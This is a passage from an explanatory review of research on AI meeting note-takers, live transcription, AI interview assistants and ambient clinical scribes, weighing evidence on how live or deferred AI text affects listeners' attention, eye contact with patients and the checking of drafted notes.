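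But a listener's task is to follow the conversation, not to watch the machine for faults. People in the simulator neglected the automation, which did harm only when it failed, whereas people in a meeting neglect the conversation, which can do harm even if every word of the transcript is correct. The engineer, for example, has still not asked about the deadline. An alarm for faults might help a pilot, but it would do little for her and might even make things worse, because she would take the alarm's silence as a sign that the notes were fine. The analogy works better after the meeting, when someone has to check the notes.

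### Meetings with an AI note-taker

None of these experiments put people in a real meeting. In the Software Finder survey, some workers admitted to skipping meetings and relying on the AI notes, which suggests that some people treat the notes as a substitute for attending. But this is a vendor survey based on self-reports, and it can't show how many of them would have skipped the meeting without AI notes.

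The survey's figure for skipped meetings also doesn't measure how often people attend but stop listening. Colleagues can see when someone has chosen to skip a meeting, but a person answering email with the camera off looks much the same as one who is listening.

Silence is hard to interpret too. Many workers told Wang and colleagues that recording can make people hesitate to speak, so a quiet participant may be listening closely and being careful about what she says. To tell caution from inattention, researchers would have to compare similar meetings with and without an AI note-taker, count how often people spoke and switched windows, and then ask them about the discussion before they saw the notes. Ideally, some of the meetings without AI would still be recorded, because the recording itself may make people hold back.

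### A good record of a poor conversation

Memory tests treat a conversation as information to take in, but people also hold meetings to work out what they think and to settle disagreements. Facilitators, who lead group discussions for a living, worry that AI can produce the notes of such a meeting even when little of this has happened. A facilitator makes this argument in Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation*. Organisations point to workshops, lists of themes and reports as proof that they have consulted people. AI can now turn a transcript into a polished report within minutes, but a reader can't tell whether the participants worked through a disagreement or the summary smoothed it over.

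Empty consultation is much older than AI, as the facilitator acknowledges, but writing a convincing report used to require somebody to spend time with what people had said. For example, transcribing an interview by hand is tedious, but the researcher hears the interview again and notices things she missed. If she uses an AI transcript, she avoids the typing but also loses that second hearing.

In *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) report similar concerns from interviews with 22 professional facilitators, conducted for Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. The facilitators stressed that saving time isn't always useful, because participants often need to do the slow work of listening, changing their minds and compromising. They said participants are also more likely to stand by a result they have struggled over together. One facilitator said something is lost when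 people "don't have the shared experience of finding it".

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to citizens' assemblies, where randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. Practitioners say that when organisers present a language model's summary of the transcript to the group as "what you said", it puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

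These arguments come from experience, and nobody involved measured participation with and without AI. Facilitators also have an interest in keeping discussions long and well facilitated, as the writer for Learning for Sustainability admits. Their main concern is AI doing the group's thinking for it, a somewhat different problem from one person tuning out. But they identify a reason tuning out may persist. If the notes look equally good whether or not anyone was listening, a manager who sees only the notes has no reason to think anything went wrong.

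Sometimes only the record matters, and then it is sensible to leave it to a machine. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found that people copied a pattern faster when they relied less on memory, but remembered less of it afterwards if they hadn't expected a test. Someone who needs only the copy therefore saves time without losing anything they need. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* notes that this depends on reliable access to the stored material later.

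The facilitators largely accept this. Several of Beacock and Saltz's interviewees thought AI could transform the sorting of large volumes of public comments. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of AI transcription when it lets the facilitator attend to the group, although one of them runs Dembrane, which makes AI tools for facilitators. The Learning for Sustainability piece says there is nothing wrong with speeding up a consultation that honestly aims only to collect responses.

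The same goes for a routine update in which the engineer needs only the dates. But she has to decide how closely to listen before she knows what people will say. If someone proposes moving her deadline during the update, the recap will report it accurately, but the others may have agreed to it by the time she reads it.

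## Why does live text pull people into reading and correcting it?

If the AI note-taker showed its notes during the meeting, the engineer could glance at the screen, see that someone had proposed moving her deadline, and object in time. A recap would come too late for that. But reading the notes takes some of her attention off the conversation, and she may start correcting them too.

Suppose a colleague promises an engineer test results by Thursday, but the note on her screen says Tuesday. She notices the new text, reads it, and has to compare it with what she remembers her colleague saying a few seconds ago. If she finds the mistake, she has to decide whether it matters and whether correcting it is her job. If she corrects it, she then has to work out what people are now talking about. At an ordinary speaking pace, she misses about 25 words if this takes ten seconds. A correct note also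 takes her attention, because she can only find out that it is correct by reading it and making the same comparison.

Live text can also help people find their place again. In *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026), viewers of ordinary slides with an AI narrator often lost track of what the narrator was describing, and some turned to the subtitles to find out. A live transcript is probably better for this than structured notes, which may be a minute behind.

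### How much live text draws the eye

*Effects of Text Chunking on Subtitling* (Rajendran, Duchowski and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier eye-tracking test in which people watched a British news report with live-style subtitles. When the words appeared one at a time, viewers spent 88% of their time looking at the text, compared with 67% when the words appeared in blocks. With single words, fast readers got ahead and looked at the gap where they expected the next word, while slow readers fell behind and had to reread.

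Rajendran and colleagues also cite early research suggesting that people read subtitles automatically, whether or not they know the language of the soundtrack. If live transcripts have the same effect, people might read them without deciding to. But television subtitles sit over the picture, and viewers expect to read them. In their own experiment, Rajendran and colleagues found signs that grouping words reduces reading time, but they turned the sound off, so their 24 viewers had to read to follow the report.

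Speed may matter too. Szarkowska et al. showed 83 people English videos with English subtitles. Faster subtitles had more effect on second-language English speakers, who spent more time on the text and remembered less. Yet these speakers may well have the most to gain from seeing the words. The study used prepared subtitles, whereas a live transcript moves as fast as people talk.

*Desirable Unfamiliarity* (Liang, Al Madi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to note-taking because it tracked people's eyes while their own speech turned into text. Twenty students each dictated five social media posts of about 250 to 300 words, using a different display each time. One display showed a plain transcript, and another corrected the transcript every ten seconds. Two more also bolded important words or phrases, and the last showed a version that a language model had shortened and reworded.

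The students spent between 39% and 56% of their speaking time looking at the text, depending on the display. But they read along a line in the normal way only 7% to 11% of the time. For the rest, their eyes jumped between words. None of these figures differed significantly between displays, although with 20 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

So people can look at live text about half the time without reading much of it. It's hard to say how much this would change in a meeting. The students were alone with a monitor and had little else to look at, whereas people in a conversation usually have a face to watch. But the students were also busy composing sentences, which left little attention for reading, so someone who is only listening might read more.

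When the students explained where they had looked, nine said they had deliberately avoided the text because it distracted them. Six said changes on the screen, such as the AI restructuring a sentence, had caught their attention, and three mentioned mistakes. Others looked to check how much they had said or whether the system was still working. One student said of the reworded version, "The changing stopped me from talking." Another grew tense when the plain transcript put full stops in the middle of sentences, and tried to speak faster to prevent it.

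Some of this movement is hard to avoid, because speech recognition software revises its transcript as more speech comes in. *MeetDot* (2021) describes a video-call system that translates captions as people speak. After each revision, the system translates the sentence again from scratch, so words people have already read keep changing. The developers call this flicker and say it makes the captions harder to read. They scroll the lines smoothly to make it less noticeable.

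### Why people want to correct the text

The most obvious reason people feel pressure to edit live text is that they can see its mistakes. Speech recognition has improved a lot, but *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) notes that background noise, unclear speech and changes of pace still reduce its accuracy outside controlled tests. Making mistakes rarer doesn't necessarily reduce the work of finding them. If one line in fifty is wrong, a person who cares about the record still has to read all fifty. At some point she will probably stop checking, which ends the pressure to edit but leaves the mistake in the notes.

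Mistakes also matter more when other people will read the notes. If the engineer accidentally writes "Tuesday" in her own notebook, she may remember what she meant, but a colleague who reads it in the team's notes may plan around it. It's also unclear who should correct shared notes. The engineer didn't write the line, but she may be the only person who noticed it's wrong, and if she leaves it, others may assume she agreed.

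The AI may also reword what someone said. A summary can turn a cautious "we could probably manage Friday" into a promise with the speaker's name beside it. One student in the dictation experiment complained that the rewording sometimes changed their meaning. Most didn't seem to mind, though, and 15 of the 20 liked the reworded version best when reading their posts afterwards. Liang and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a lot of rewording. That seems right for a casual post about a hobby, but people may tolerate much less in minutes that commit them to a deadline.

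Correcting a note immediately can be reasonable. The engineer remembers "Thursday" now, but by the end of the meeting she may not, and then she would have to check the recording to tell that "Tuesday" is wrong. If she waits, she can keep her attention on the conversation, but she may lose the chance to fix the mistake easily. Waiting gets harder the more she worries about a wrong record.

Nobody seems to have directly measured the pressure to edit live notes. That would require showing people live notes during a conversation, recording when they felt the need to correct something, and testing what they missed at those moments. Liang and colleagues measured where people looked, but their speakers had nobody to listen to and no text to correct while they spoke. The Michigan lecture experiment didn't measure this pressure either, because its AI text had no mistakes to correct. The best available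 evidence comes from studies of people who had to talk to someone while monitoring an AI system.

### Speaking notes instead of writing them

In *Anchornote*, Hundiwala and Monroy-Hernández (2026) tested whether speech could replace writing in a brainstorming session. Their system runs on augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view of the room. To make a note, a person starts recording and speaks, and the words appear live on a virtual sticky note half a metre in front of them. When they stop, a language model condenses what they said into a title of two or three words. Both partners can see the notes and arrange them around the room.

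In the first phase, 12 undergraduates worked in pairs on topics about their campus. Each pair held two sessions of 10 to 12 minutes, one with paper sticky notes and one with Anchornote, in varying order. They started each virtual note with a hand gesture and could not delete notes. For the second phase, the researchers replaced the gesture with a button, added messages showing when the system was recording or summarising, and let people delete notes. Four of the pairs came back to try this version for 15 minutes. The paper gives the sample as 20, apparently by counting these eight people twice.

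| Average rating (1 to 7) | Paper notes, 12 people | First Anchornote version, 12 people | Revised version, 8 returning people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 2.92 | 4.17 | 3.63 |
| Smoothness of conversation | 6.00 | 4.08 | 4.88 |
| Interruptions from the tools | 2.67 | 5.42 | 3.75 |
| Connection with partner | 5.50 | 4.33 | 4.38 |
| Balance of participation | 6.08 | 4.58 | 5.38 |

People liked not having to write, and one said it let them just think out loud. But they used much of the effort they saved to check whether the system had started recording and had transcribed them correctly. One described being "focused on the system rather than the prompt". Once, the system transcribed "too much work" as "open sesame", which derailed the conversation. People couldn't edit a note's text, so to correct a mistake they had to make the note again and sometimes repeat the idea aloud.

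The live text also changed what people were willing to say. One participant could think an idea through before writing it on paper, but with Anchornote "felt like I had to have the idea finalized" before speaking. Some people therefore held back tentative ideas. In a brainstorming session, this may be worse than missing what somebody else says, because the others can't build on an idea they never hear.

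The ratings improved with the revised version but were still worse than for paper. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new controls, because the eight people had also had practice and did not repeat the session with paper. Hundiwala and Monroy-Hernández don't test any of the differences for statistical significance, which is sensible with so few people. The question about interruptions also differed. It was about pencils and paper in one case and about gesture problems, transcription errors and delays in the other.

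Many of the problems came from the glasses and the gestures, so a note-taker on a laptop might well interrupt people less. But the study shows that people can still have plenty to do when a tool takes over the writing. How much they benefit depends on whether they can ignore the tool while it works. Clear signals that it was recording and an easy way to delete bad notes both helped.

### Suggestions during an interview

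An interviewer has to listen to an answer, judge whether it is complete and think of the next question, often within a second or two. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) studied how 18 interviewers managed this with live AI text beside the video call. Their tool, ProbeAssist, suggests follow-up questions rather than writing notes, so the interviewers had no record to correct. But they still had to notice the text, read it, compare it with what the interviewee had said and decide whether to use it.

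The interviewers had one to ten years of experience. Each conducted three online interviews, planned for 10 to 15 minutes, on time management, team projects and relations with supervisors. The interviewee was a trained research assistant, which the interviewers did not know. She answered from her own experience but deliberately left things out so that they would have something to follow up on.

The interviewers always did the first interview without AI, then used two versions of ProbeAssist for the other two, in varying order. In the on-demand version, they clicked a button to see a few phrases summarising the answer and up to two short phrases suggesting what to explore. In the proactive version, a complete question of up to 15 words appeared automatically when the interviewee finished an answer. If the AI found nothing worth pursuing, it displayed a message to move on to the next question.

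| Average per interview | No AI | Keywords on demand | Full questions, proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 5.83 | 9.83 | 8.72 |
| Follow-ups that drew on the AI | none | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| Follow-ups the interviewer thought of | 5.83 | 6.44 | 5.72 |
| Length in minutes | 10.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| Self-rated interview quality (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 6.04 | 5.90 |

Interviewers asked significantly more follow-up questions with either version of the AI than without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the AI's questions added to the interviewers' own, because interviewers still thought of about the same number themselves. But the interviews with AI were also longer, and the rise is much smaller when measured per ten minutes, from about 5.8 follow-ups without AI to about seven with it. The interviewers' own questions fell from about 5.8 to about 4.6 per ten minutes. The suggestions may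 have left interviewers less time to think, or the extra questions may have led to longer answers.

The order of the interviews could also have led to more follow-ups, because interviewers had already talked to the same person once and had some practice by the time they used the AI. The interviewee had been told to leave things out, which probably gave the AI more to suggest than an ordinary conversation would. The interviewers rated quality themselves, so the ratings don't show whether the extra questions produced more useful answers.

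Interviewers' ratings of their mental load did not differ significantly between the three interviews, but many interviewers described the AI as demanding. They talked about "juggling" their own questions with the AI's, and one compared it to holding a conversation with two people. Some felt judged when the AI prompted them to move on while they still wanted to ask something.

Good suggestions could be more of a burden than bad ones. An interviewer could dismiss a poor suggestion at a glance, but had to weigh a good one against the question they already had in mind. One interviewer said of the suggestions, "the better it is, the higher the mental workload." Some kept wondering about a promising question after deciding not to ask it.

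If this is right, better AI won't necessarily be less distracting. The problem may be smaller for notes than for suggestions, because readers always have to decide what to do with a good suggestion but don't have to correct an accurate note. However, a good note can show readers a point they missed, and then they have to choose between thinking about it and listening to what comes next.

Even short delays caused problems. On-demand text took an average of 3.3 seconds to appear, and proactive questions took 1.9 seconds. The interviewee experienced these delays as unexplained silences, though they would hardly matter to someone working alone. One interviewer focused more on when the answer would end, so that she could click the button, than on the answer itself. Sometimes a good suggestion arrived after the conversation had moved on, and going back to it felt strange.

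The interviewers also described benefits. The AI reminded them of details they had forgotten and suggested questions when their minds went blank. Some found that they could pay more attention to the interviewee when they didn't have to take notes or work out how to phrase a question, but others felt more scattered because they had one more thing to control. These benefits and drawbacks may have roughly cancelled out on average, which could explain why ratings of mental load didn't rise. But 18 people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and practice may have made the later interviews easier, hiding some of the load that the AI added.

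Neither version suited everyone. Some people wanted to ask for help only when they needed it, while others found asking distracting. One person wanted control when she had a clear line of questioning, but automatic suggestions when she felt lost, which is also when she would have the least attention for reading them.

### Why another interview tool seemed to reduce effort

*InterFlow* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite, because interviewers reported much less mental effort with its AI tool. The tool displays the interviewer's prepared questions, highlights the current one and shows the elapsed time. When the interviewer clicks a button, it summarises the last half minute in a short note. During pauses, it also shows brief tags, such as "no specific steps described", suggesting what the interviewer might follow up.

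Twelve non-expert interviewers each interviewed the same person twice, for up to about 25 minutes each time. They used InterFlow for one interview and a simpler system for the other, in varying order. On average, they rated mental demand at 2.75 with InterFlow and 4.83 with the simpler system, and effort at 2.67 and 5.25. They also found InterFlow less distracting, with ratings of 2.83 and 5.17. These differences are large, even for a small study.

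But the simpler system also used AI. It had a text editor for notes next to a chat panel, where the same OpenAI model that produced InterFlow's tags posted suggestions while people talked. So the study shows that one live AI assistant was less tiring than another, but not that either was easier than interviewing with a notebook and no AI. Liu and colleagues did compare AI with no AI and found no significant change in load, which is compatible with the InterFlow result. They cite InterFlow as evidence that AI can reduce interviewers' load, but its comparison doesn't support a claim that broad.

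The tools also do different jobs. ProbeAssist mainly gives the interviewer more ideas to consider, whereas InterFlow takes over some of the interviewer's work, such as tracking questions and writing down answers. Before building InterFlow, Wen and colleagues watched six people conduct interviews for their own research. Five took notes, and some had to stop the conversation to write. With InterFlow, interviewers asked for a summary about nine times per interview and wrote about five short notes of their own, often about things that weren't audible, such as a frown. This is plausibly easier than writing everything by hand, but the study had no interviews without AI for comparison.

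Shorter text probably helped as well. Two experts in qualitative research, who rated the suggestions without knowing which system they came from, gave the simpler system's an average of 2.66 out of 3 and InterFlow's 2.21. Interviewers still preferred InterFlow's, because the simpler system's were often long and took too long to read during a conversation. Only about 10% of InterFlow's tags and 16% of the simpler system's suggestions led to a question, which is less than one per interview.

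Interviewers may have saved some of this effort by not checking the notes. About 29% of InterFlow's tags contained a factual error, and its summaries captured what the interviewee had said only 77% of the time. If interviewers had checked and corrected the tags and summaries during the conversation, the tool would have saved them much less work. A low effort rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the notes were good, and it would be risky to use the summaries as a record without checking them against the recording.

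Another way to spare the interviewer is to have somebody else deal with the AI's text. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second interviewer read the follow-up questions that GPT-4o produced, chose which to pass on and could edit them first. The person listening no longer has to sort the questions, but a second person is needed. One interviewer whom Wen and colleagues observed said it was hard to find a partner who understands the project and is free at the right time.

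Even with InterFlow's brief tags, some interviewers who worked by video noticed fewer facial expressions and small gestures when they looked at the tool, but they thought the help was worth it. Interviewees sometimes noticed a pause while the interviewer read, which one compared to talking to someone briefly distracted by a phone message. Interviewees still said they were comfortable with the AI, but one suggested that they didn't mind because the interviews were about subjects such as watching Netflix.

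## Do clinicians attend more to patients when the note is drafted after the visit?

A doctor taking a patient's history does much the same job as an interviewer, but most ambient scribes show the doctor no text until the patient has finished talking. There is fair evidence that doctors look at their patients more when using one of these tools than when typing. It is much less clear whether the timing of the text contributes to this, because the studies usually compared the tools with typing.

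### From conversation to draft

To use an AI scribe, the doctor asks the patient's permission and starts a recording on a phone or computer. After the consultation, the doctor stops the recording and the scribe drafts a medical note, with separate sections for the patient's complaint, the findings, the diagnosis and the plan. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes a commercial scribe, DAX Copilot, whose draft was usually ready in less than a minute. The doctor then reviews the draft and adds it to the patient's record. Some scribes transcribe during the visit, but the doctor still sees no draft until it is over.

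Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used six scribe products between them. Five of the products wrote the note after the visit and one wrote it during the visit. If the mix is similar elsewhere, clinics are probably the largest real-world use of AI output that appears only after a conversation ends, because so many doctors already use a scribe. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that a scribe had drafted more than 208,000 notes at the University of Wisconsin's health system alone.

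### Eye contact in Singapore

The most direct evidence on attention comes from *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), a time-motion study of nine clinicians from seven specialties at Singapore General Hospital. Each clinician held one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and another, within two weeks, with typed notes. Five trained observers sat in the room and timed what people did during 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe. Drafts typically appeared 10 to 30 seconds after the consultation ended.

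| Average per consultation | Typed notes | Ambient scribe | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the visit spent looking at the patient | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Documentation time, in minutes | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Length of the visit, in minutes | 11.5 | 10.9 | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.1) |
| Total time per patient, in minutes | 13.7 | 13.2 | −0.6 (−2.6 to 1.4) |

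The adjustment accounts for differences between clinicians and between new and returning patients. The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In an 11-minute visit, the gain in eye contact is about 50 seconds, with an interval from about 12 to almost 90 seconds. The saving in documentation time is less certain, because the low end of its interval is only three seconds.

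Eight of the nine clinicians looked at their patients more with the scribe than they did with typed notes, with relative increases of 4% to 36%. Seven spent less time on documentation. With so few clinicians, one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the averages, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model is less reliable with nine people.

These clinicians still used the computer during visits when they had the scribe. Documentation time covers all their computer use before, during and just after the visit, including the wait for the draft. With the scribe, they spent only about 2.3 minutes per patient outside the visit, so at least two of the 4.5 minutes at the computer must have come while the patient was in the room. The same calculation for typed notes gives at least three minutes. The scribe therefore seems to have freed about a minute of the visit, most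 of which went to looking at the patient. Tan and colleagues did not record what the clinicians were still doing at the computer.

These clinicians had practiced for an average of 21 years, and all had produced at least 30 notes with the scribe in the previous three months. Tan and colleagues chose experienced users to see the tool at its best, so a beginner might gain less. The clinicians also chose which session to use the scribe in. They could have saved it for an easier clinic, although both sessions had similar numbers of patients and similar shares of new ones.

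Everyone in the room knew when the scribe was running. Clinicians knew it was being evaluated, so they may have made a point of looking at the patient while using it. The observers may also have counted doubtful glances more generously, and nobody checked their timings because a second observer would have been intrusive. The study may also have made typing look worse than usual, because clinicians had to finish each note during the consultation or straight after it so that the observers could time them. Anyone who normally leaves notes until the evening would have had to type more in front of patients.

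Eye contact is also an imperfect sign of attention. A doctor can look at one patient while thinking about the next, and a doctor who looks at the screen to type what a patient says still has to listen to it.

### What patients and clinicians noticed

Most patients who know about the scribe say it helps their clinician pay attention to them. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. An Australian evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found that 68% of surveyed patients thought their clinician had spent more time speaking directly with them and less looking at the screen than at previous visits. But these patients were judging from memory, and people may be reluctant to criticise a doctor's new tool while they are still in the clinic.

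Studies that compare ratings of visits with and without a scribe find smaller effects. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, analysed surveys from 8,120 patients of a US university hospital system. Patients whose clinician used a scribe had 13% higher odds of being more satisfied with the time the clinician spent with them (confidence interval 1% to 26%). Patel and colleagues describe this in their conclusion as a gain in perceived attention, but the survey measured attention separately, and time was the only area in which they report a detectable difference.

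*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found a larger difference in a network of emergency departments. With AI, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening, compared with 76.6% without it. Staffing or crowding could have affected the scores, and patients were no more likely to recommend the department with AI.

In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch general practitioners, before and after the practitioners began using a scribe. Documentation time fell by 43 seconds per consultation (confidence interval 31 to 56 seconds). Patients' ratings of communication rose by only 0.11 on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. Such questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect an extra 50 seconds of eye contact, especially when most patients are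 already satisfied.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that clinicians at six US health systems reported giving patients more attention after 30 days with a scribe. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (Engan, Landstad and colleagues, 2026), 71% of 31 doctors and psychologists in Norway agreed that the tool made them more attentive. Neither study had a comparison group, and the Norwegian clinicians had all volunteered to try the tool.

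Interviews give a better idea of how doctors might use the extra attention. Huang and colleagues shadowed five of their Toronto doctors at work and had the other 12 demonstrate how they used their scribes, then interviewed all 17. Ten said they could listen better and better show that they were listening. One said, "I can't schmooze and type at the same time." Two noticed more of what patients didn't say, such as a change of mood or a patient guarding a painful spot. But some doctors used their freed attention to look up a patient's history or order medication while the patient was still talking, which may be good care but is still time spent at the computer.

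Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, heard similar accounts in Dubai. Eight psychiatrists interviewed trained actors, first while typing notes and then with a scribe, and both groups discussed the experience afterwards. One actor, playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, kept picking at her dress. She said the psychiatrist noticed immediately when using the scribe, while psychiatrists who were typing took longer. However, the scribe always came second, so the psychiatrists had already had some practice with the scenarios. They had also never used a scribe before, so some of their enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

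### What patients hold back and the microphone misses

Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors suspected that some patients were holding back because of the scribe, which would make the extra eye contact less useful. One patient agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another didn't want a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. Some doctors don't mention the scribe when they expect a difficult conversation, and write those notes themselves.

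It's hard to know how often this happens. Huang and colleagues didn't interview patients. In the Dutch study, most GPs and patients thought a scribe could make it harder to discuss subjects such as domestic violence or addiction, but most patients said they didn't feel inhibited themselves. The patients who agreed to an interview may have been more comfortable than others.

Psychiatric patients may have more reason to worry about who will see the record. One of the Dubai actors, who had played a patient with schizophrenia, thought such a patient might refuse a scribe. Another wondered whether someone in a disturbed state of mind could understand what they were agreeing to. Only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record, though they might be more careful with real patients than they were in this simulation. Asking properly also takes time. One Toronto doctor needed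 two to five minutes to explain the scribe to new patients, in appointments that typically lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

The other common complaint, from 14 of the Toronto doctors, was that the scribe left out anything that wasn't said aloud. One doctor talked with a patient who had metastatic cancer about her weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both of them knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and the note left it out. When a patient points and says "it hurts here", the scribe records only the words. A doctor who looks up from the keyboard may therefore notice more about the patient but have less of it recorded in the note.

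Many clinicians get around this by speaking for the microphone. When a patient points, one Toronto doctor says "right there on your medial left knee", and a psychiatrist in Dubai ended up telling a patient that they were fidgeting. Ten of the Toronto doctors thought this running commentary helped patients understand what was happening. But doctors who do this are still thinking about the note during the visit, and some observations are not suitable to say aloud. One doctor felt a lump, told the patient only that it needed further investigation, and wrote down the more worrying details afterwards. A Dutch GP became less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries less accurate.

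Five of the Toronto doctors also found they remembered less about their patients. One used to reread her own note from the previous month and recall the whole case within 15 seconds, but she couldn't do this with the scribe's notes. She suspected that writing the note had helped her remember the visit. This fits the experiments in which people remembered fewer words from lists they expected to keep. So a doctor could look at a patient more during the visit and still remember less of it at the next one. Five people's impressions are weak evidence for this, but the eye-contact figures don't rule it out, because Tan and colleagues didn't test the clinicians' memory of the visits.

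### What the randomised trials measured

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a scribe, so keen doctors or easier clinics are unlikely to explain the results. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, lists three such trials. They mainly measured clinicians' time and well-being, and none appears to have measured attention to the patient directly.

The largest study, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes for two months. Time spent in notes, the main outcome, fell by 9.5% relative to usual care with one scribe, Nabla, and did not clearly change with the other, DAX Copilot. The surveys asked about burnout, workload, safety, accuracy and usability.

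The Wisconsin trial gave 66 doctors and other practitioners a scribe in three randomly ordered waves. Its main outcomes were professional fulfilment and burnout, and its ten others included documentation time, task load and trust in AI. Afshar and Baumann list "greater focus on the patient" among the benefits, based on interviews with ten clinicians after the trial. Twenty of the 856 patients invited also gave interviews, and they described their clinicians as more present and attentive. So few took part that their views may not be typical.

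The third trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), had doctors at Duke University try two products in turn and measured the effect on burnout. According to HIStalk, a health technology news site, the participants were the first 160 people to return a survey. The trial didn't measure attention, and because it compared two ambient scribes with each other, it couldn't have shown much about whether either is better than typing.

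A follow-up to the UCLA trial comes closest to measuring attention. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a plan to compare patients' ratings of the doctors in each group. One of the four main questions is whether the doctor listened carefully. The record contained no results when UCLA Health last edited it, in January 2026.

The follow-up could easily miss a real improvement. Doctors in the trial used their scribe in only about 30% of visits, but the analysis will include every eligible visit to doctors who were given one. If the scribe raised ratings only in the visits where doctors used it, the overall average would rise by about a third as much as the ratings for those visits. Patients could also return the survey up to six months after the visit, when they may not remember much about how the doctor listened.

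### The keyboard and the delay

When a doctor switches from typing to an ambient scribe, the doctor's hands are free, software decides what goes into the note, and no new text appears on the screen until the visit ends. The Singapore study tested these changes together against typing, so its 7.4-point difference can't be attributed to the delay in showing the text. The more obvious explanation is that doctors no longer had to type.

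In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine family doctors in a mock clinic in Toronto, each seeing four patients played by members of the research team. Without an AI scribe, the doctors spent an average of 22.5% of the encounter, or a little over three minutes, typing during the conversation. With a scribe, they did no typing during the conversation. They may have done more work afterwards instead, because work after the conversation rose from 16.2% to 23.2% of the encounter, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study did not measure where the doctors looked, so it doesn't show how much of the three minutes they spent attending to the patient.

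If scribes help by reducing typing, doctors who hardly type in front of patients should gain little, and the Dutch study suggests this is true. Almost all the GPs said they barely typed during consultations and saw no change in how they and their patients interacted. Some used to write their notes while the patient undressed for an examination, and with the scribe they just waited. One of the Dubai psychiatrists also felt equally empathetic with and without the scribe, and Bokhari and colleagues suggest that people who can type without dividing their attention have less to gain. But the Dutch researchers didn't time eye contact, so the GPs may have changed more than they realised.

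Much of the other evidence has the same problem. In the Wisconsin trial, 55 of the 66 practitioners had previously typed at least some of their notes, so those who praised the scribe for letting them focus were probably comparing it with typing. They might have benefited about as much from having a human assistant take the notes, or from writing the notes after the patient had left.

A scribe that showed its draft during the visit would also free the doctor's hands, so it might produce just as much eye contact, or the doctor might spend the freed time reading the draft. To find out, researchers would have to give the same doctors the same scribe and show them the draft during some visits but only after others, which none of these studies did.

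The nearest evidence comes from the Toronto doctors whose scribes displayed a live transcript. They often liked seeing that the tool was working, but the moving text distracted them, and some occasionally paused the conversation to correct a mistake. This is reason to suspect that live text also draws attention away from the conversation in a consultation, although Huang and colleagues studied too few doctors to compare products. Hiding the text can also be unsettling. One of the psychiatrists in Dubai, who was used to taking notes, felt anxious during the consultation about whether the scribe was working.

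## Do people check notes that arrive after the conversation?

A doctor who stops typing can look at the patient more, but somebody still has to check what the scribe wrote. Deferred output helps the doctor listen, but the main objection is that it moves the checking to a time when the doctor's memory has faded, the next patient is waiting, and the draft reads well enough to sign. Most people seem to check their notes, though some spend two minutes and others an hour, and there is very little evidence on how many mistakes either group catches.

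### What social workers do with their drafts

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work. The researchers held 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. Bruff, one of the researchers, described the results in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

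Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. A few could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years.

But even the enthusiasts had found mistakes. One draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed them before filing the record. Other drafts named the wrong people, or mentioned the weather or a family's pets when the important point was that a child was distressed by her parents' arguments. One social worker called the AI's language about the children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

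Everyone agreed that the social worker was responsible for checking the draft, but not on what checking should involve. Some went through it line by line and took so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed it for glaring errors and pasted it into the council's system. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care law organisation, some of the skimming happened under extreme time pressure. Some people saw "loads and loads of risks" in the technology, while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record.

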